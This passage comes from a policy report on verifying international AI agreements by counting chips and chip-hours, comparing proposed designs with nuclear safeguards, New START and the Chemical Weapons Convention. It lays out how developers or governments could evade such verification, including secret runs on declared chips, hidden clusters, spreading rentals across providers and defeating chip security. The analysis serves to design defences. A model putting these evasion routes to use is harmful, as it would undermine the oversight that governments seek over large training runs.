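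The rule still depends heavily on what suppliers know. A company that sells servers in Malaysia may know its customer but not the customer's tenants, and tenants can sublet. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot ignore obvious signs, but a well-disguised parent company could still escape notice. A developer might also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. The 7,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 41 days if the developer could make them work together efficiently. Whether the rule would treat those sites as linked would depend on how BIS interpreted its definition.

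An earlier American rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, requires something closer to a tenant declaration. Applicants for certain chip-export licenses must list remote users located in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or with an ultimate parent there. The buyer must also check its customers' identities, and an independent laboratory must confirm the capabilities of each shipment before it leaves the United States.

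Both rules give information to the US government, which has not agreed to share it with an international body. But an agreement could require the same facts from both the country that hosts the accelerators and the country whose companies use them. If Malaysia declared that its data centers rented 10,000 accelerators to Chinese companies and China declared that its companies used 6,000 there, inspectors could investigate the discrepancy of 4,000. This would be much like matching a uranium export with the corresponding import. It would work only if both governments could identify the real users and did not agree on the same false figure.

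The November rule also removed a category of US export controls that covered model weights. The previous administration had created the category in January 2025, but in May of that year BIS announced that it would not enforce the regulation containing it. The United States has extended its controls on access to chips while formally giving up one of its few attempts to control model weights.

### Would a few large companies be enough?

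An agreement about the largest training runs would naturally start with the five hyperscalers, and the total number of declarants would be manageable. Owners outside the top five had about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days needs 29,000, so at most 200 of these owners could have had enough. The real number would have been much lower, since some, such as CoreWeave, held far more than 29,000.

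But exempting the smaller owners would leave out 5.8 million, almost as much hardware as the 6.1 million that the five leading developers were using at the time. The two figures overlap because some of those developers rented from neoclouds or owned their own chips. The exemption would also give developers a reason to rent from the smaller owners.

Smaller owners may be catching up, judging by the latest sales figures. NVIDIA reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. According to Tunguz, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion and all other customers for $47.5 billion, or 44 percent. Based on his growth rates, the other customers' share was about 31 percent a year earlier. But it was already 45 percent in the quarter before the latest one, so the rise may be leveling off.

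These figures are consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the hyperscalers' share of compute rose during 2024 and 2025. The Nvidia figures are newer and measure spending in one quarter, while Epoch AI counts chips accumulated over several years. Nvidia's sales also leave out the accelerators that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and Google's own chips make up most of its capacity. The hyperscalers may therefore still own a large majority, but negotiators should not assume that their share will keep rising.

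The concentration also helps China much more than it helps the United States. The five largest owners are all American, so Chinese inspectors would know where to start. American inspectors would be most interested in the 5 percent or so that Chinese companies own, along with smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI groups the Chinese owners into a single category and has left the breakdown by company for later work. Companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent probably hold large shares, but the United States would need China's government to provide the full list and would have few independent records to check it against.

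## What proposed AI agreements use instead of a material balance

Even if every owner, landlord and tenant filed a report, inspectors would need a way to test each one. According to the United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the European Union, the United States and China had all introduced measures by mid-2025 under which AI developers report on their own systems, but self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

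AI has no substance to weigh, so proposed agreements combine a count of chips with other evidence of what the chips did. The proposals differ mainly in how much they rely on the count.

### Accounting for chip-hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes closest to a material balance. It covers three tasks: finding the chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that safety tests used the right model. For the second task, a data center keeps a record of its jobs and inspectors verify as many of them as they can. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation:

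unexplained chip-hours = declared chips × hours − verified chip-hours

A data center with 10,000 chips like those in the earlier examples has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 2.9 percent of the total. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 97 percent of the chips' time, including idle time. If ten such data centers each left 2 percent unexplained, each would stay under the limit, but their combined unexplained hours would be enough for nearly seven times the limit.

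The first term in this calculation comes from the hardware declaration. If the company left 500 chips off its list, the calculation would omit 1.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors could verify every declared hour without noticing.

Most of the tools for verifying jobs need years of research, but *Mechanisms to Verify* argues that physical access can often replace them. For example, inspectors could make sure, without seeing any code, that chips work in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry answers to customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in ordinary training. The arrangement would work well against very large runs but less well against small ones, because a single group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days.

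### Six layers and four ways to cheat

Baker and colleagues would have companies declare the large groups of chips they own and how they use those chips. Declarations of use would include model weights, training data and code, so inspectors would examine them only with technology that keeps the contents secret. Declarations of ownership are less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

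A company could cheat in four ways, and inspectors would need a check against each.

| What the company does | Check built into the chips | Check with separate devices | People who might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates how it trained a model | Chips sign a certificate for each job | Inspectors re-run samples of the job | AI researchers and engineers |
| Truthfully reports a model that breaks a rule | Protected part of the chip runs agreed tests | Separate chips run the tests | Researchers who know the model |
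| Uses declared chips for a secret run | Certificates cover everything a chip does | Network taps and power sensors | Staff who manage the chips |
| Builds a hidden cluster | Chips refuse work that nobody approved | Inspectors trace chips from factory to scrap | Builders, suppliers and technicians |

The six layers are the built-in checks, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. Each layer, if complete, would cover all four kinds of cheating.

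The list of chips matters most for catching secret runs and hidden clusters. It would be nearly sufficient for an agreement that only capped the computing power each country owned. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would then need the ownership declarations and a search for hidden clusters, and could ignore what the chips were doing.

Adding layers of verification against one kind of cheating does not help with another. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a secret run on declared chips but only 30 percent of finding a hidden cluster. A well-informed cheater will build the hidden cluster, so inspectors will have only a 30 percent chance of catching them.

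### One false declaration

Suppose a company declares that it used all 10,000 of its chips for 100 days to train a model with 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In fact, 8,000 chips did that work, and the other 2,000 trained a secret model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Inspectors counting the chips would find every one in its place. The only odd figure in the declaration would be the utilization of 32 percent, where 40 might be normal, and the company could blame equipment failures.

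If the chips' security worked, the 2,000 chips would have signed certificates for a second model, and the company could not have deleted those certificates. But a government might have found a way around the security. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in relevant Intel and AMD technologies, and think current AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough.

Network taps could then reveal that the 2,000 chips were exchanging data that did not belong to the declared job, depending on where the taps are. Taps on the connections between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign hardware. Taps farther out might miss the secret run if all its traffic stayed within one group of chips.

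Inspectors might next catch the hidden work by re-running parts of the declared job and measuring power. They could work out that 10,000 chips should have finished the job in 80 days, and that the chips had drawn more power than the declared work needed. That evidence would be suggestive at best, because the hidden work takes up a fifth of the site's capacity, and Kimpson and colleagues found that measuring total energy use can fail to reveal a share that large.

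If all the devices failed, the company's engineers would still know that the job had run on 8,000 chips. In the whistleblower program that Baker and colleagues describe, the company would regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the inspectors. Each employee would read the part of the declaration about their own work, on a screen that the company's escort could not see. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they talked. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A secret project with 2,000 chips might need far fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number further.

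Any of these findings would lead to further investigation. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then take more samples at that site, then seek permission for more intrusive tests. In an extreme case, they could demand that the company switch off its chips during the investigation.

If each of the six layers had an independent 50 percent chance of catching the lie, all six would miss it only 1.6 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems fair for accidental failures. But a government that planned the violation would attack them together, and a small team of loyal engineers could defeat whistleblower programs and interviews at once. Baker and colleagues also expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical layers until research on those layers has made substantial progress. With only the three personnel layers, the chance of missing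 the lie rises to 12.5 percent if they are independent, and to 50 percent if they always fail together.

### Inspectors at every large site

The MIRI draft relies less on what companies report. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary submission of chips probably cannot give enough assurance, because some owners will refuse and the United States and China will each assume that the other is hiding some. Governments would therefore find the chips by combining mandatory reports with sales records, power data, intelligence work and inspections of suspected sites. Once the chips are in monitored facilities, the declaration is largely no longer needed, and assurance comes from monitoring the chips.

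Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Monitoring would begin by distinguishing training from the use of existing models. Permitted medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods. If access meant one inspector on duty day and night, each site would need 8,760 hours of inspection a year, about 22 times what INFCIRC/153 allows for routine inspection of a reactor. Better chip security might later reduce the number of inspections.

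A government could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors, and it would already have everything it needed to start training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk. If the chips and chip factories were destroyed, a violator might have to spend a decade or more rebuilding first, but their proposal keeps the hardware so that people can keep using today's AI models. They also say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and propose starting with transparency measures.

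### What the United States and China are discussing

Actual negotiations are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, an event held on 23 November, described a formal dialogue and an emergency channel as moving forward. An incident notice is a kind of declaration. It can be useful without inspections because a government has little reason to invent a dangerous failure and ask for help with it, but a lack of notices would not show that no incidents had occurred.

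The day after that event, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They start with the commitment and ask how to turn it into a concrete claim that the other side can check. They discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and call for research that both countries can trust.

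Under this approach, how much a chip count matters depends on the claim being checked. Verifying that a developer ran certain safety tests before releasing a model does not require knowing how many chips a country has, but verifying that nobody in the country is training above a limit does. Shih and colleagues are cautious about timing because the methods vary in maturity and need more testing before the two governments could agree on practical arrangements.

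### How ready the tools are

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and separately judges how well each would suit domestic rules, a bilateral deal, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by companies. The main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. These are the six that Ansari places at the core of treaty verification:

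| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Partly deployable now, the rest near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs research and development |
| Separate processor that monitors a chip inside a sealed case | Needs research and development |
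| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |

The finding is sound for four of the six. The two exceptions are visiting data centers and watching factories, which are the main ways to check a declaration of hardware. Ansari also rates chip registries as near-term. The immature tools are the ones for checking how companies use the chips or for stopping them. By these ratings, governments could verify a good part of a chip ledger years before they could verify a limit on training.

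The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, without a panel of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more pessimistic view. Secret government projects may be further along than the published work shows.

Ansari estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take six to eight years or more, with 18 months to four years for development and four years for rollout. Ansari compares this with how long a few companies will keep making nearly all advanced chips, which might be until around 2032 in the pessimistic scenario and 2036 in the optimistic one. Work that began today would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, too late in the first scenario and comfortably in time in the second. The scenario dates depend on guesses about Chinese manufacturing and distributed training, so they are better evidence that delay is risky than that any specific year is a deadline.

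Lack of funding is one reason for the slow progress. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of designs, and an expected $2 million to $10 million the following year for hardware mechanisms more broadly, which would buy a few hundred H100s.

### Which nuclear precedent

Ansari quotes a 2023 paper in which Mauricio Baker, later the lead author of the six-layer design, concluded that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties to levels that nuclear arms control managed successfully. Brundage, his co-author on that design, considers the analogy between compute and nuclear material better than many people think. Horowitz and Kahn reject the non-proliferation framework altogether. Panda and McKeon object instead that writers on AI confuse IAEA safeguards with the verification of arms control between rivals.

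Safeguards check a country's promise to have no nuclear weapons, while in arms control two countries keep their weapons, agree on a limit and check each other. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged data twice a year, gave each missile and bomber a unique identifier, and allowed up to 18 inspections annually, but neither had to account for its plutonium.

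A chip ledger looks more like the New START lists than like the accounts of a fuel plant. Arms control also tolerated more uncertainty, because a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with hundreds. But the New START lists were easier to verify than a chip ledger would be. Satellites can see missile silos and bomber bases, each side had only hundreds of items, and missiles, unlike chips, have no commercial use. Verification still depended on both governments' consent. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

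Panda and McKeon's warning has practical consequences. An agreement that lets both countries keep training large models is closer to arms control, so its chip count could be approximate. A ban such as the MIRI draft is closer to safeguards, where a small violation matters, but it would lack the material accountancy that makes safeguards work.

The other disagreement is about which ingredient governments would control. Baker and Brundage have in mind the thousands of specialized chips behind the largest projects, which are scarce and take up space, while Horowitz and Kahn see AI as knowledge and software that people can copy. Each side is right about its own subject, so Horowitz and Kahn's objection rules out accounting for weights or methods but does not show that governments cannot count chips. Baker's conclusion, however, depends on preparations that, judging by Ansari's ratings, governments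 have mostly not made.

Martin and Kelly (2026) rely on neither nuclear precedent. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This shifts attention from the hardware to the companies' procedures, which is also how the Chemical Weapons Convention treats industry.

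### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Nuclear material is unusual because few businesses need it. Thousands of ordinary factories handle chemicals that could go into weapons, which makes chemicals a harder case and in some ways a closer parallel to AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. Ansari lists its inspections and its classification of chemicals among the precedents for AI.

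The convention sorts the most important chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard agent, and a country may keep no more than one metric ton of these in total for research and protection. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes but can convert to mustard agent in one step. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that plastics makers now use in huge quantities.

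Governments collect declarations from their companies and send them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A plant that handles more than one ton of thiodiglycol a year must declare it, and the OPCW can inspect plants that handle more than ten. For phosgene, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tons. Many plants that make other organic chemicals must also report, because they could switch to making more dangerous ones.

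About 5,000 plants are open to inspection. In a normal year before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected 241, which works out to about one visit every 20 years for the average plant, though it inspected the most sensitive ones far more often. Inspectors look at equipment and records, and sometimes take samples, to check whether the plant matches its declaration and is making no Schedule 1 chemicals.

They do not draw up a balance for the whole country. Chemical reactions conserve atoms but can consume thiodiglycol, and a factory can make more of it from common materials that no schedule lists. The declaration thresholds also leave gaps. A plant may handle one ton of thiodiglycol without declaring it, and that ton could in theory yield 1.3 tons of mustard agent. Trade records provide a partial check, but exporting and importing countries often report different amounts for the same chemical.

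The Chemical Weapons Convention has been very good at eliminating weapons that governments admitted to having. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 metric tons of chemical agents, and by July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all of it. Inspectors could weigh the agents, count the shells and watch the destruction.

Syria showed how little this proved about undeclared weapons. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. Syria joined the convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals at 23 sites. By June 2014, ships had removed the declared chemicals from the country. In April 2017, sarin killed at least 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The sarin had chemical markers that matched Syria's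 production.

An OPCW team had doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014. It compared documents, interviewed officials and found traces of undeclared agents in samples. It identified 26 problems, 19 of which were still unresolved when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been connected to chemical weapons.

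The OPCW could tell that the declaration was incomplete but not how much was missing, because the only records of total production were Syria's own. A closed material balance would have given inspectors an independent total for whatever had passed through declared plants, but it would not have solved the problem by itself, since material accountancy also failed to find Iraq's secret program. Syria is also an extreme case, because a government at war was hiding weapons it intended to use. It is better evidence about a country's opening declaration than about routine factory inspections.

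An AI ledger would have one advantage over Syria's declaration, because chip makers and server companies outside the country could supply an independent total for imported chips. A serious disadvantage is that a finished training run leaves no evidence in the building like the residues investigators found years after Syria had made its agents.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member that suspects cheating demand a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, not even in Syria. A right to visit undeclared data centers could likewise go unused if every request were a public accusation.

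### Accountancy and its substitutes

The designs replace different functions of material accountancy with different tools, some much further along than others.

| Function | Nuclear material accountancy | Proposed AI designs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Kilograms unaccounted for, with a margin of error | Chips missing from a list, and chip-hours that no verified job explains |
| Continuity | Seals and cameras, with a new measurement if they fail | Custody checks, cameras and permanent access for inspectors |
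| Timely warning | Goal of one month for high enriched uranium | Seconds with sensors on the chips, months with periodic declarations |
| Proof of correctness | Inspectors measure the material themselves | Inspectors re-run samples of declared work or rely on signed records |

Counting chips is more exact than most nuclear measurements of quantity, and governments could start doing it soon. The relevant count for training limits, however, is chip-hours, and that count is only as reliable as the methods for verifying computing jobs.

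Continuity is harder to replace. After a monitoring failure in a data center, inspectors can recount the chips, but they cannot recover the record of what the chips did during the failure. In the earlier example, the allowance for unexplained time was 694,000 chip-hours. If monitoring of all 10,000 chips failed for three days, 720,000 chip-hours would be unexplained. Honest operators would have equipment failures too, so they could also exceed the allowance.

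Checking declarations more often can give timely warning, but Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the frequency. Since 10,000 chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, checking that often instead of quarterly would cost about 30 times as much. They also note that detecting a violation a few hours earlier may be worth little if governments then take days to decide what to do.

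Proof of correctness depends least on the hardware declaration, because inspectors can re-run a sample of a company's declared work without knowing how many chips it owns. When a nuclear inspector measures a drum, the amount of uranium in it goes straight into the material balance. Re-running an AI job, by contrast, confirms only that the company reported it honestly, so inspectors still need the list of chips to know how much other work the company could have done.
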